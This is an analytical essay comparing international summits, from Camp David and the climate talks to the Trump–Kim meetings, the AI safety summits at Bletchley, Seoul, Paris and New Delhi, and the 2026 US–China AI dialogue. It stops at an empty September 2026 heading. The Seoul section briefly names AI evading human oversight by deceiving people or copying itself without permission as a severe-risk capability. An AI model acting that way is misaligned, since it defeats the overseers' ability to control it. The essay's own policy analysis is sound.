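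People who were at Camp David still disagree about why the talks failed. Barak blamed Arafat, who he said had rejected every offer without making one of his own. In The New York Review of Books' *An Interview with Ehud Barak*, he dismissed the complaint about preparation, pointing out that the Palestinians had had since 1993 to decide what they wanted. He also asked whether waiting until August would have helped. Malley and Agha blamed all three parties and the distrust that had built up since Oslo. Miller thinks no mediator could have succeeded, because neither leader was strong enough at home and the gaps between the two sides were enormous. Chatham House (2018) points out that Barak's coalition had never accepted his proposals. In Putnam's terms, an agreement may therefore have lain outside his win-set as well as Arafat's.

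Dennis Ross, who led the American team, agreed in *Camp David* (Ross, Grinstein and colleagues, 2001), an exchange of letters, that Arafat had asked for more preparation, but said that Arafat had then refused to let his negotiators do any. According to Ross, they would not even discuss security until Israel conceded the eastern border. If Ross is right, preparation was thin because Arafat was reluctant to make a deal, and another three months would have changed little. Malley and Agha replied that distrust and Barak's tactics could explain the same behaviour. Barak was holding back too, which suggests that neither side wanted to prepare by showing what it would accept.

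### Copenhagen, 2009: leaders arrive at the end

In 2007 governments decided to negotiate a new climate agreement and finish it in Copenhagen in December 2009. They largely agreed on the facts because of earlier scientific assessments. But by mid-2009 the main draft had grown to about 200 pages, with thousands of brackets marking disputed wording, because any country could add text and few would remove their own. They disagreed most about how much each country should cut its emissions, whether China and India should accept international checks, and who should pay.

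A month before the Copenhagen conference, several leaders meeting in Singapore conceded that a treaty would not be ready. About 120 heads of state and government still went to Copenhagen. Most arrived in the last days of the two-week conference, so officials had little reason to compromise earlier. The leaders found a text that nobody could have finished in two days.

About 25 countries worked on a new agreement on the last day of the Copenhagen summit, and President Obama settled the final points with the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa. He announced the deal before most delegations had seen it. The Copenhagen Accord, about three pages long, recognised that warming should stay below 2°C and invited countries to list their own emissions targets by the end of January 2010. Rich countries promised nearly $30 billion over three years and set a goal of raising $100 billion a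 year by 2020.

The conference needed consensus to adopt the accord. Venezuela, Bolivia, Sudan, Tuvalu and a few others objected through the night, some because the text was too weak and some because they had played no part in writing it. The conference therefore only "took note of" the accord, acknowledging that it existed without adopting it.

Most newspapers reported Copenhagen as a failure, and it did fail to produce a treaty. But the accord named sums and dates, and more than 80 countries sent in targets or planned actions. In December 2010 the next conference, at Cancún in Mexico, formally adopted the 2°C goal and the finance pledges, over Bolivia's objection. The text had changed little in substance, but by then every country had had a year to read it and a chance to take part in the decision.

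### Paris, 2015: pledges first, leaders at the start

The draft that officials brought to Paris was still more than 50 pages long, with brackets around most of the important choices. But the preparation differed in three ways.

Each country had been asked to write its own emissions pledge before the conference, and more than 180 had done so by the time it was under way. Negotiators therefore had almost no need to settle who should cut how much, which they had failed to do in Copenhagen. The United States and China had also announced their targets together in November 2014, a year ahead. The French hosts invited leaders to the opening day. About 150 came, made short speeches and mostly went home, leaving ministers and officials with instructions to reach an agreement and nearly two weeks to do it.

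The summit still nearly failed over one verb. The final draft said rich countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide targets for cutting emissions. The American delegation had expected "should", because a new legal obligation might have required approval from a hostile Senate. The French treated the word as a drafting mistake, an official read out the correction, and the conference adopted the Paris Agreement minutes later, on 12 December 2015.

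This success came with weak obligations. Countries must submit a pledge every five years, but the agreement does not oblige them to achieve it. Many promised roughly what they already planned, so the agreement was shallow, as Downs and his co-authors use the word. UN estimates at the time put the resulting warming at about 3°C, well above the agreed goal. The United States left in November 2020, rejoined three months later and left again in January 2026.

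Leaders came at the end of the Copenhagen conference and at the start of the Paris one. This probably mattered, but it is hard to say how much, because other things had changed too. By 2015 solar power was far cheaper, and China was more willing to limit its use of coal. Paris also owed a good deal to Copenhagen, since the 2009 accord had introduced self-chosen pledges and the French designed their conference to avoid the Danes' mistakes.

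### Singapore, 2018: four points and a promise of talks

In March 2018 South Korean envoys told Trump that Kim wanted to meet him, and Trump accepted immediately. Working-level talks began only weeks before the summit. Trump cancelled the summit in May, reinstated it about a week later, and met Kim in Singapore on 12 June.

The joint statement was about a page long and had four points. The two countries would establish new relations and try to build a lasting peace on the Korean peninsula. North Korea would "work toward complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula". Both would recover the remains of soldiers missing since the Korean War. The statement included no timetable for disarmament, no list of weapons or sites, and no method of verification.

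The two governments meant different things by denuclearisation. The United States meant that North Korea would give up its weapons, while North Korea also meant an end to the American nuclear threat, which could include American protection of South Korea and Japan. On the five levels described earlier, they had agreed on the agenda and on a phrase that covered two different aims.

Singapore was an opening summit, so it should be judged mainly by the talks that followed. The statement promised negotiations led by Secretary of State Mike Pompeo and a senior North Korean official "at the earliest possible date". North Korea returned 55 boxes of remains in July, but its foreign ministry accused the Americans of making gangster-like demands after Pompeo visited Pyongyang that month. Pompeo appointed Stephen Biegun as envoy in August, but Biegun had no counterpart who would negotiate with him until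 January. According to American accounts, the North Korean officials even then had no authority to discuss nuclear weapons, which they said was a matter for Kim.

An opening summit is supposed to give officials a mandate to negotiate, but this one did the reverse. Kim's officials received no mandate, and since Trump had shown that he would meet Kim without one, Kim had little reason to let them bargain.

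### Hanoi, 2019: the offers meet for the first time

Biegun spent three days in Pyongyang in early February 2019, and the two teams worked on a draft in Hanoi in the week before the summit. They made some progress on secondary matters, such as opening liaison offices, but left the central trade to the leaders, who met on 27 and 28 February.

Kim offered to dismantle the nuclear complex at Yongbyon, where North Korea makes plutonium and enriches uranium, with American experts present. In return he wanted the UN to lift the civilian parts of five sets of sanctions it had imposed in 2016 and 2017. North Korea called this partial relief, since there were eleven sets in all. The Americans replied that those five contained nearly all the measures that hurt North Korea's economy, including the bans on exporting coal, textiles and seafood. They also said the North Koreans had not made clear which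 buildings at Yongbyon the offer covered.

Trump asked for much more. He wanted North Korea to close other enrichment sites, and according to later press reports he gave Kim a paper calling on the country to transfer all its nuclear weapons and bomb fuel to the United States. Kim refused. The leaders cancelled their lunch and a signing ceremony, and Trump flew home.

Better preparation might not have produced a deal, because the two sides valued Yongbyon so differently. But working-level negotiators could have discovered that in private, before Kim travelled for about 60 hours by train and was refused in front of the world's press. Experts can also settle narrower questions, such as which buildings counted and which sanctions mattered most.

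Trump and Kim met briefly at the border between the two Koreas that June and agreed to restart talks. Their officials met in Stockholm in October 2019, but the talks broke off after a day. North Korea resumed tests of intercontinental missiles in 2022. In August 2026 Trump said that it had 57 nuclear weapons. The Straits Times' *Trump says will meet North Korea’s Kim in 2026* (2026) found this figure in line with earlier estimates of 50 to 60. In November the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that North Korea was expanding an enrichment facility at Yongbyon, according to Fakti's *Trump* (2026).

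The White House still defends the meetings. An official quoted in The Straits Times' *US, South Korean officials see little chance of Trump-Kim meeting in 2026* (2026) said the meetings had stabilised the peninsula. North Korea did stop testing nuclear weapons and long-range missiles for some years, though it had announced the pause two months before Singapore. The failure seems to have made another summit harder. Trump visited Asia in November 2026 hoping to see Kim, but Kim went to a ski resort and did not meet him. Lim Eul-chul, a specialist on North Korea quoted in The Standard's *Why Kim didn't meet Trump, despite the hype* (2026), thinks Kim concluded from Hanoi that he could get on with Trump but could not trust the United States. Koh Yu-hwan, another specialist, said a proper summit would first need envoys and working-level talks.

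### Twelve summits compared

The following table compares these six summits with the Cold War cases. "Prior agreement" refers to the five levels described earlier: agenda, facts, aims, terms and finished text. Several entries are judgements that another reader might make differently.

| Summit | Prior agreement | Technical preparation | Result at close | Five years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris 1960 | Agenda; some terms on nuclear tests | Strong on tests, weak on Berlin | Collapse | Partial test ban in force; Berlin unsettled |
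| Vienna 1961 | Agenda | Some on tests, little else | Short communiqué; agreement only on Laos | Berlin Wall built; Laos deal broken; partial test ban in force |
| Glassboro 1967 | Almost none | Little | No agreement; friendly parting | Treaty limiting missile defences signed |
| Moscow 1972 | Nearly finished text | Strong | Two arms agreements | Missile-defence treaty in force; more warheads on both sides |
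| Camp David 1978 | Aims on Sinai; agenda on the Palestinians | Strong, mostly American | Two frameworks | Egypt and Israel at peace; no Palestinian self-government |
| Geneva 1985 | Agenda | Strong, but talks stalled | Joint statement of aims | Intermediate-range missile treaty in force; strategic arms treaty unfinished |
| Reykjavik 1986 | Agenda, understood differently | Strong on both sides | No agreement | Both treaties signed |
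| Camp David 2000 | Agenda | Months of talks; no common text | No agreement; promise to continue | Years of violence; no peace agreement |
| Copenhagen 2009 | Facts; broad aims | Strong, but the draft was unusable | Accord that the conference noted | Main terms adopted at Cancún |
| Paris 2015 | Aims; national pledges; some terms | Strong | Treaty adopted | In force almost everywhere; pledges too weak for the goal |
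| Singapore 2018 | Agenda | Weak | Four-point statement | No talks; missile tests resumed |
| Hanoi 2019 | Agenda | Weak on the central trade | Collapse | No talks; missile tests resumed |

Summits with stronger technical preparation seem to have produced better results. Singapore and Hanoi had the weakest preparation of the recent cases and the fewest lasting results. Camp David in 1978 and Reykjavik had little prior agreement but strong preparation, and treaties followed both. Glassboro is an exception, since a treaty followed it despite weak preparation. A table like this cannot show that preparation caused the better results.

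### Why the table cannot prove cause

The main difficulty in comparing summits is that leaders do not hold them at random. A government that wants a deal will let its officials prepare one and make concessions at the table, so its wish for a deal can explain both the preparation and the success. Sadat wanted peace and a new relationship with the United States, and brought Carter a list of concessions. If Ross is right, Arafat wanted neither to prepare nor to agree. Comparing the two Camp David summits may therefore reveal more about Sadat and Arafat than about the effect of drafting.

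An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose there are 100 summits, half on easy disputes and half on hard ones. Easy disputes end in agreement 80% of the time and hard ones 20% of the time, and preparation makes no difference. Governments prepare thoroughly for 40 of the easy summits but only 10 of the hard ones, because officials make little headway on hard disputes. The 50 prepared summits produce 34 agreements, and the 50 unprepared ones produce 16. Anyone who looked only at these totals would conclude that preparation doubles the chance of success.

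The distortion can also make preparation look harmful when it helps. Suppose preparation raises the chance of agreement by 20 percentage points in every case, but governments mostly prepare for hard disputes, covering 40 of those and 10 of the easy ones. The prepared summits will then produce 26 agreements out of 50, and the unprepared ones 34 out of 50. Climate talks may be an example, since governments prepare for them for years precisely because they are so difficult.

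To correct for this, a researcher would have to compare summits on equally difficult disputes, but nobody can measure difficulty independently of the result. People call the disputes at Camp David in 2000 impossible partly because the summit failed, and Dayan thought the Sinai dispute was insoluble five days before the leaders settled it.

The table also leaves out summits that never took place. Some never happened because the leaders were waiting for an agreement their officials never reached, and others because ministers could sign the agreement without them. Fakti's *Trump* reports that in early December 2026 Trump was still saying of Kim "We will meet", with no date or place. If they never meet, a list of summits won't show whether waiting did harm or prevented a disaster.

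The choice of cases also favors famous summits. A walkout makes a better story than a dull meeting at which leaders approve what their officials wrote, so historians and memoir writers cover Hanoi and Paris in 1960 and overlook dozens of routine summits. All twelve cases here are famous, some for failing and others, like Reykjavik, for what came after an apparent failure. An unprepared meeting that achieved nothing and harmed nobody would probably not have been included.

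The cases are also not independent. The French prepared differently because Copenhagen had gone badly, and the Hanoi summit took place on terms set in Singapore. Reykjavik and Geneva share the same leaders and the same treaties, so treating them as two successes for early meetings is close to double-counting.

The five-year limit is arbitrary as well. The treaty on missile defences counts in Glassboro's favour because the leaders signed it about a month before the five years ended. Under a four-year limit, Glassboro would be counted as having produced nothing. The strategic arms treaty of July 1991 falls within five years of Reykjavik but not of Geneva, although both summits contributed to it.

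Evidence from inside a single summit avoids some of these problems. Dated drafts and minutes can show who changed position, when, and after talking to whom, as the Soviet minutes of the night session at Reykjavik do. Historians can use the 1978 Camp David drafts in the same way, but the Camp David summit of 2000 had no common text, and its participants disagree about what Arafat turned down. The offer was 91% of the West Bank according to Malley and Agha, and about 92% according to the introduction to Barak's interview.

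## What did the AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi achieve?

None of the four AI summits required governments to restrict what AI developers do. But the first two, at Bletchley Park and Seoul, set up much of the current international system for studying frontier AI. This includes a regular scientific report, a network of government testing institutes, and company safety policies that lawmakers in the EU and California have since built on. The Paris and New Delhi summits attracted more countries but added little on safety.

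### Bletchley Park, November 2023

In May 2023 the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI met Rishi Sunak and argued that Britain could lead a summit on governing AI, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025). Sunak announced the summit the following month. In September the UK government published five objectives for it, and Sunak's two representatives began formal talks with other countries and with developers.

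The most contentious decision was whether to invite China. Hawks in Sunak's party were opposed, but his team thought an agreement without China would mean far less. They invited China without knowing whether it would accept, and it sent its vice-minister of science, Wu Zhaohui.

The Bletchley summit prompted companies to publish safety policies before it opened. Britain released an overview of the safety practices that developers were starting to use, and seven companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, responded with their own policies. A week after the summit, the responsible minister reported this in UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

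The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's main text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or because people failed to control them. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to develop policies that could differ from country to country. They thus agreed on the facts and, loosely, on the aims. Britain released the declaration on the first morning, so officials must have finished it beforehand.

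On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries, the EU and ten companies discussed testing without China. This led to a chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), under which governments would "plan" to help test frontier models before and after release, and to share the results where they safely could. The companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models.

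Some accounts treat the two texts as one. Cuéllar (2023), who took part in the summit as president of the Carnegie Endowment, wrote in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* that 28 governments, including China, had signed a joint commitment to testing before release. But the chair's statement lists a much smaller and mostly Western group.

Britain also commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead an international report on the science of AI safety, with an advisory panel from the participating countries. Britain and the United States each announced a government AI safety institute. The British institute had £100 million in funding and was soon testing unreleased models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the institute began large-scale tests as soon as his company gave it access to a model.

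### Bletchley against the hopes for it

The experts at GovAI's workshop had suggested six kinds of outcome, and Bletchley produced at least part of each. Governments issued a shared statement on extreme risks. Britain publicised its own policies, officials from many countries learned about the dangers, and South Korea and France agreed to host the next two meetings. Bengio's panel was a small step towards an international institution, though nobody created an organisation to audit models or set standards.

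The result fell furthest short on company commitments. Garfinkel and Heim reported several ideas from the workshop, including that developers spend a minimum share of their resources on safety or pause if a model produced certain test results. No company promised either at Bletchley.

Workshop participants had also disagreed about China. Several thought the summit might be the only chance to bring China into AI governance, while one thought the summit would be less productive with China taking part. Garfinkel and Heim suggested smaller side meetings could ease the problem, and Britain did roughly this by discussing testing separately. But this meant the summit's most practical result did not cover Chinese developers.

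A week before the summit, Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) set more modest tests. It argued that Bletchley would not produce a regulatory framework but could still succeed if it established a shared understanding of the main risks, helped governments learn about the technology, and began a process that gave a prominent place to countries with little AI capacity. It would also be a good sign if a comparable AI power agreed to host the next meeting.

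Bletchley passed most of these tests. It did least well on including other countries. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and India endorsed the declaration, but neither India nor any African or Latin American country took part in the testing session.

Commentators disagreed about how much this was worth. A Lowy Institute critique called the declaration a jumble of platitudes and pointed out that all 193 UNESCO members had already agreed a text on AI ethics in 2021. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day and defended the summit in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He conceded that the texts were thin and thought the word "summit" might have been a mistake, because the event was closer to a conference. But he expected the dates of the next meetings, the first only six months away, to make both governments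 and large companies do some work.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, with leaders joining by video. The leaders of the ten countries and the EU that had discussed testing at Bletchley signed a short declaration, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU adopted a longer statement the next day. China signed neither. All the texts appear in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

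The ministers' statement came closer to negotiable terms on safety than anything else governments signed at the summits. It named two kinds of capability that could pose severe risks: giving meaningful help to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work out thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in France. If they had succeeded, governments would have had something like a shared test for which models needed special safeguards.

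The leaders also stated a "shared ambition" to link their safety institutes in an international network. The wording was weak, but officials acted on it. The United States chaired the network's first meeting, held in San Francisco that November, and members began testing models together. The network has survived a change of government in Washington, but it and its British and American members have dropped "safety" from their names. Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December 2025 the network took a new name that refers to measurement, evaluation and science.

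The third result was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed them at Seoul and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The signatories included OpenAI and Meta from the United States, Mistral from France, and Zhipu from China. Each promised to publish a safety framework in time for the summit in France, explaining how it would assess and manage severe risks.

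*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the main promises. The companies would assess their models' risks, set thresholds beyond which a risk was intolerable, and undertake "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risk below the threshold. A company that honoured this last promise might have to give up a profitable product while its rivals carried on.

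The company text does better than any of the governments' texts on the four questions used earlier to detect a cosmetic result. It specified who had to act and by when. Only three signatories (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had already published such a framework, so the others were promising something new. Anyone could check whether a company had published a framework, but each company could choose its own thresholds, and nobody was responsible for checking whether it observed them.

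### Have the companies kept their promises?

By METR's count, twelve of the twenty signatories had published frameworks by December 2025. The eight that had not included Mistral and all three Chinese signatories. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* also counts eight without frameworks, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names only six. The difference is probably IBM and Samsung, which signed at Seoul but which Stelling and colleagues list neither among the companies with frameworks nor among those without.

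The first assessment came out as the deadline passed in February 2025. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, graded the original sixteen signatories on whether they had kept every part of the promise. None scored above B−, and six received an F, according to the group's press release, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, in the Journal of Cyber Policy. The grades reflect one organisation's opinion, and several companies published frameworks later.

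The most detailed study is by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French organisation that rates AI developers' risk management. They scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company finds risks, decides which are acceptable, reduces them, and organises its own oversight. Scores ran from 0% for no mention of a criterion to 100% for exemplary treatment. Two researchers scored the frameworks, and two others reviewed the scores.

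Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and OpenAI scored 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest at 8%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. In their frameworks, companies often used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity, and phrases like "may consider" where they might have to pause development. As the long and short clauses on testing showed earlier, such wording makes a promise almost impossible to break.

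These scores are low partly because they measure AI companies against aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. A fairer comparison might be with what AI companies have already done. A framework that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so companies cannot say they have all done as much as they could. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, which came third with 24%.

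A more serious limitation is that Stelling and colleagues assessed documents, not conduct. A careless company with a detailed framework would outscore a careful one with a vague framework. They give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests, although it had promised to share evaluation results. xAI's draft framework had set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattack. The final version, published in August, left the thresholds out.

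Companies have since backed away from the most demanding promise. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. Some had made pausing depend on what competitors did. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using mostly public information and a survey that five of the companies completed. The highest overall grade was C+.

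The institute campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI and chose reviewers who mostly share its concerns. Mistral, which received an F, objected that the method penalises companies that let customers download and adapt their models. The index also covers much more than the Seoul commitments, so its grades do not measure compliance with them. But the finding about pauses directly concerns the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks are too high. It also depends less on the reviewers' opinions than the grades do, because anyone can compare successive versions of a company's policy.

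Downs et al.'s model predicts this pattern, since the Seoul text contained no penalty for a company that refused to stop work on an AI model while its rivals continued. A company can reasonably protect itself by agreeing to pause only if its competitors do, but if every company sets that condition, none may ever pause.

Lawmakers have begun to supply some of the missing enforcement. California now requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million each time they breach their own framework. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models must give their frameworks to the regulator. Stelling and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows exactly what counts as a breach in California, and a vague framework will be hard to breach. Even so, the ozone treaties developed in a similar way, with governments building stronger rules on a weak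 first text. The lawmakers might have acted without Seoul, but they would have had fewer company frameworks to build on.

### Paris, February 2025

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and gave it five themes: public-interest AI, work, culture, trust and safety, and global governance. The first summit had been entirely about safety, which was now only part of one theme. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists the projects that Anne Bouverot, who led the preparations, wanted to launch, including a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a scheme to provide computing power to poorer countries.

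In a memo written before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues argued that the wider agenda could bring in more countries. They also warned that it might draw the summits into broader arguments, such as those over social media, and involve many companies with no connection to frontier models.

In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who attended, described the Paris summit. Companies were due to present the frameworks they had promised at Seoul, but outside organisations hurriedly arranged those sessions in hotels around the city. The organisers put discussion of Bengio's newly finished report in a back room. Meanwhile President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI.

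A draft of the leaders' statement leaked before the end of the first morning. Ó hÉigeartaigh found it vague, with no firm commitments and hardly any reference to Bletchley's aims. Later that day The Times reported that the United States had insisted the statement not mention existential risk, the environmental effects of AI, or the United Nations. That account is second-hand, and if the Americans set those conditions, France did not meet them all. The final text had "inclusive" and "sustainable" in its title.

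On the second day, Vice President JD Vance told the summit, "I am not here to talk about AI safety". He criticised countries that wanted burdensome regulation and offered the United States as the partner of choice for AI. The United States then refused to sign the statement. Many attendees suspected that its language on diversity and inclusion was part of the reason.

Britain also refused to sign, saying the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with national security. About 60 countries signed. China was among them, as Ritchie and colleagues note, although it had not signed at Seoul.

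Whether the summit collapsed depends on what it was for. France called it to promote investment and widen the discussion of AI, and it did both. France also wanted a joint statement. The meeting did not break up, and most of those attending signed the statement. But the United States, which has the most advanced AI companies, publicly rejected it, so the summit failed in part even by France's own standard.

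The Paris summit failed much more clearly by the standard set at Seoul, since its statement contained no thresholds for severe risk, but France had not promised any. After Bletchley, CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* had predicted that South Korea and France would be as free as Britain to shape the agenda around their national goals. Because no safety negotiation was taking place, Paris is better described as a change of purpose by the host, followed by a diplomatic failure over the statement, than as a negotiation that collapsed.

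### New Delhi, February 2026

India's AI Impact Summit was the largest of the four and the first in a developing country. Tens of thousands of people attended, and the subjects included child protection, jobs, electricity use, and access to AI in poorer countries. India also used the summit to attract investment and said it expected more than $200 billion over the following two years.

On the last day, Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI". RTÉ's *UN touts panel for 'human control' of AI at global summit* (2026) reported that he warned against bureaucracy and centralised control. The same day, the United States and India signed a separate declaration supporting a global approach friendly to entrepreneurs.

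It then also signed the main declaration. India had planned to release the declaration on Friday 20 February but waited a day to collect more signatures, according to Free Malaysia Today. Eighty-six countries had signed when it appeared. The earlier draft had left blanks only for the number and names of the signatories, so the extra day apparently added countries without strengthening the promises.

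The declaration describes security in AI systems as important and recognises "industry-led voluntary measures". It calls for a deeper understanding of security risks but does not commit any government to regulate AI. The Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm, seems bolder by comparison.

Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, dismissed the text as "another round of generic voluntary promises". She saw the American signature as evidence against it, arguing that a government that had refused to sign in Paris would sign only what the AI industry approved of. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who campaigns for strict safety rules, called the commitments "not completely inconsequential". He thought the most important thing was that there were any at all, and he wanted countries to develop them into binding law.

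Kak's inference is a little too quick, since a government can sign a useful agreement that its companies also like. But the declaration probably required little of the United States, since Kratsios had rejected global governance the day before its release. The Seoul commitments give Russell's hope some support, because they did feed into law. However, they required named companies to produce a particular document by a particular date. The New Delhi declaration gives lawmakers much less to work with, so Kak's verdict fits the text better.

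### Changed politics or less agreement?

The summits moved away from safety after Seoul, and there are two common explanations. One is that politics changed. Donald Trump returned to office three weeks before the Paris summit, and Britain's Labour government delayed the binding rules it had promised for the most powerful models, possibly because it feared losing American investment. The other is that each summit opened with less agreement on safety than the one before, which left leaders with less to adopt.

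The timing counts against an entirely political explanation, at least one centred on Washington. The declaration that leaders signed at Seoul in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president and Rishi Sunak was still prime minister, already called the next meeting the "AI Action Summit". France had therefore chosen a broader purpose more than five months before the American election.

It is also doubtful that each summit started with less agreement. Bletchley opened with a finished declaration but no international scientific report, network of institutes or company commitments. Paris could build on all of these and on the ministers' plan for thresholds. New Delhi had an almost complete text. Preparation had not declined and the facts were better established than in 2023, but governments no longer shared the aim of using these summits to make frontier AI safer.

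The United States and Britain also refused to sign the Paris statement for different reasons. The American government objected to regulation in general, which fits a change in politics. Britain complained that the statement did too little on security, which suggests its officials had failed to agree on the substance with France. A stronger text on security might have won Britain's signature, but probably not America's if it had included new rules for developers.

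The same American administration attended the Paris and New Delhi summits, so comparing them helps to separate the explanations. The administration refused to sign the Paris statement but signed the New Delhi declaration, though it had become no friendlier to global governance. American politics had changed little in that year, so the most likely reason is that India offered a text the Americans could accept. In Putnam's terms, the declaration fell inside the American win-set because it required so little.

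Even if governments had agreed on thresholds in the summer of 2024, while Biden was still president, a voluntary statement would probably not have protected the safety agenda. The pledges Biden accepted at the G20 summit in Rio that November did little to restrain Trump.

The evidence fits a combination of causes. France first made safety a minor topic, and the American election then made it very difficult to restore its priority. The results that survived both changes mostly had people whose job was to continue them. The institutes had staff and budgets, and Bengio's report had a team of writers. The thresholds had no such team, and neither France nor India was obliged to take them up.

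## What have the Trump–Xi meetings of 2026 produced on AI?

By late November 2026, three meetings between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had produced an official dialogue on AI between the United States and China and a plan for a channel to warn each other of serious incidents. An American official also reported an understanding that humans should take part in military decisions. The two governments announced no limits on what AI developers may build or release.

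### The first attempt, 2023–2024

President Joe Biden and Xi met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, and agreed that their officials should talk about AI. The officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Chinese state radio, as relayed in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*, said the talks were professional, covered technical risks and global governance, and included a Chinese complaint about American restrictions on China's AI industry. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI. The two sides issued no joint text and announced no second round.

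In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already promised this in 2022, so the statement was new mainly for China. The statement has no means of verification, and neither government was probably planning to let a machine decide. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article from May 2026, credits the Geneva talks with producing the statement. That may overstate their role, since the officials met only once, six months before the statement.

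The talks stalled for several reasons, and it is hard to tell which mattered most. The Americans came to Geneva to discuss dangerous uses of AI and would not negotiate over their chip controls, so China had little to gain from a second round. Biden left office in January 2025, and Trump spent much of that year in a trade war with China. The dialogue also seems to have had no staff to arrange the next meeting, unlike the safety institutes that date from the Bletchley summit. The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years.

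### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. During the visit, his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on AI, particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to The Straits Times' *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. Anthropic had recently withheld its Mythos model from public release over a similar concern, that hackers could exploit it.

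China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the presidents had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Its spokesman talked about improving AI governance for the common welfare of the international community, which could cover almost any AI issue, and did not mention non-state actors.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit does not mention AI, although Bessent had called the AI talks one of the trip's three most important achievements. It does list 200 Boeing aircraft, more than 400 beef plants and an agreement about poultry. Perhaps officials thought a promise to talk was too insubstantial to include.

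Specialists also disagreed about how much the promise mattered. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) called the promise a significant outcome that had received little attention. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* was less enthusiastic about the summit as a whole, noting that the new Board of Trade, meant to handle "non-sensitive goods", left AI and advanced chips "outside the room".

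### Four months before officials met

Bessent expected the AI talks to begin within four to eight weeks, or by mid-July at the latest. They had not begun by 21 July, when the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that officials were planning to meet shortly before Xi's September visit to Washington.

Relations over AI had not improved in the meantime. Just before the G7 summit in June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models. The Washington Examiner reported that the order was a response to a hacking incident linked to China. The administration was also considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

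China's commerce ministry confirmed on 24 September that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during the latest round of trade consultations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired it. According to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese outlet UDN, the two sides agreed to create a channel for major AI incidents and to meet again before the end of the year.

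If UDN is right, the presidents announced in Washington what their officials had already settled. The date of Xi's visit probably helped prompt the talks, since officials waited four months and then met just before he arrived.

Attaching AI to the trade talks put it under two senior chairmen who could speak for their presidents, probably with more authority than the diplomats in Geneva had. It also lets the governments exchange concessions on AI for concessions on other issues, as the leaders at the 1978 Bonn summit did with oil and stimulus. But a dispute over tariffs could now interrupt work on incident reporting, and neither a Treasury secretary nor a vice-premier for the economy has a technical staff that tests AI models.

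### Washington, September 2026

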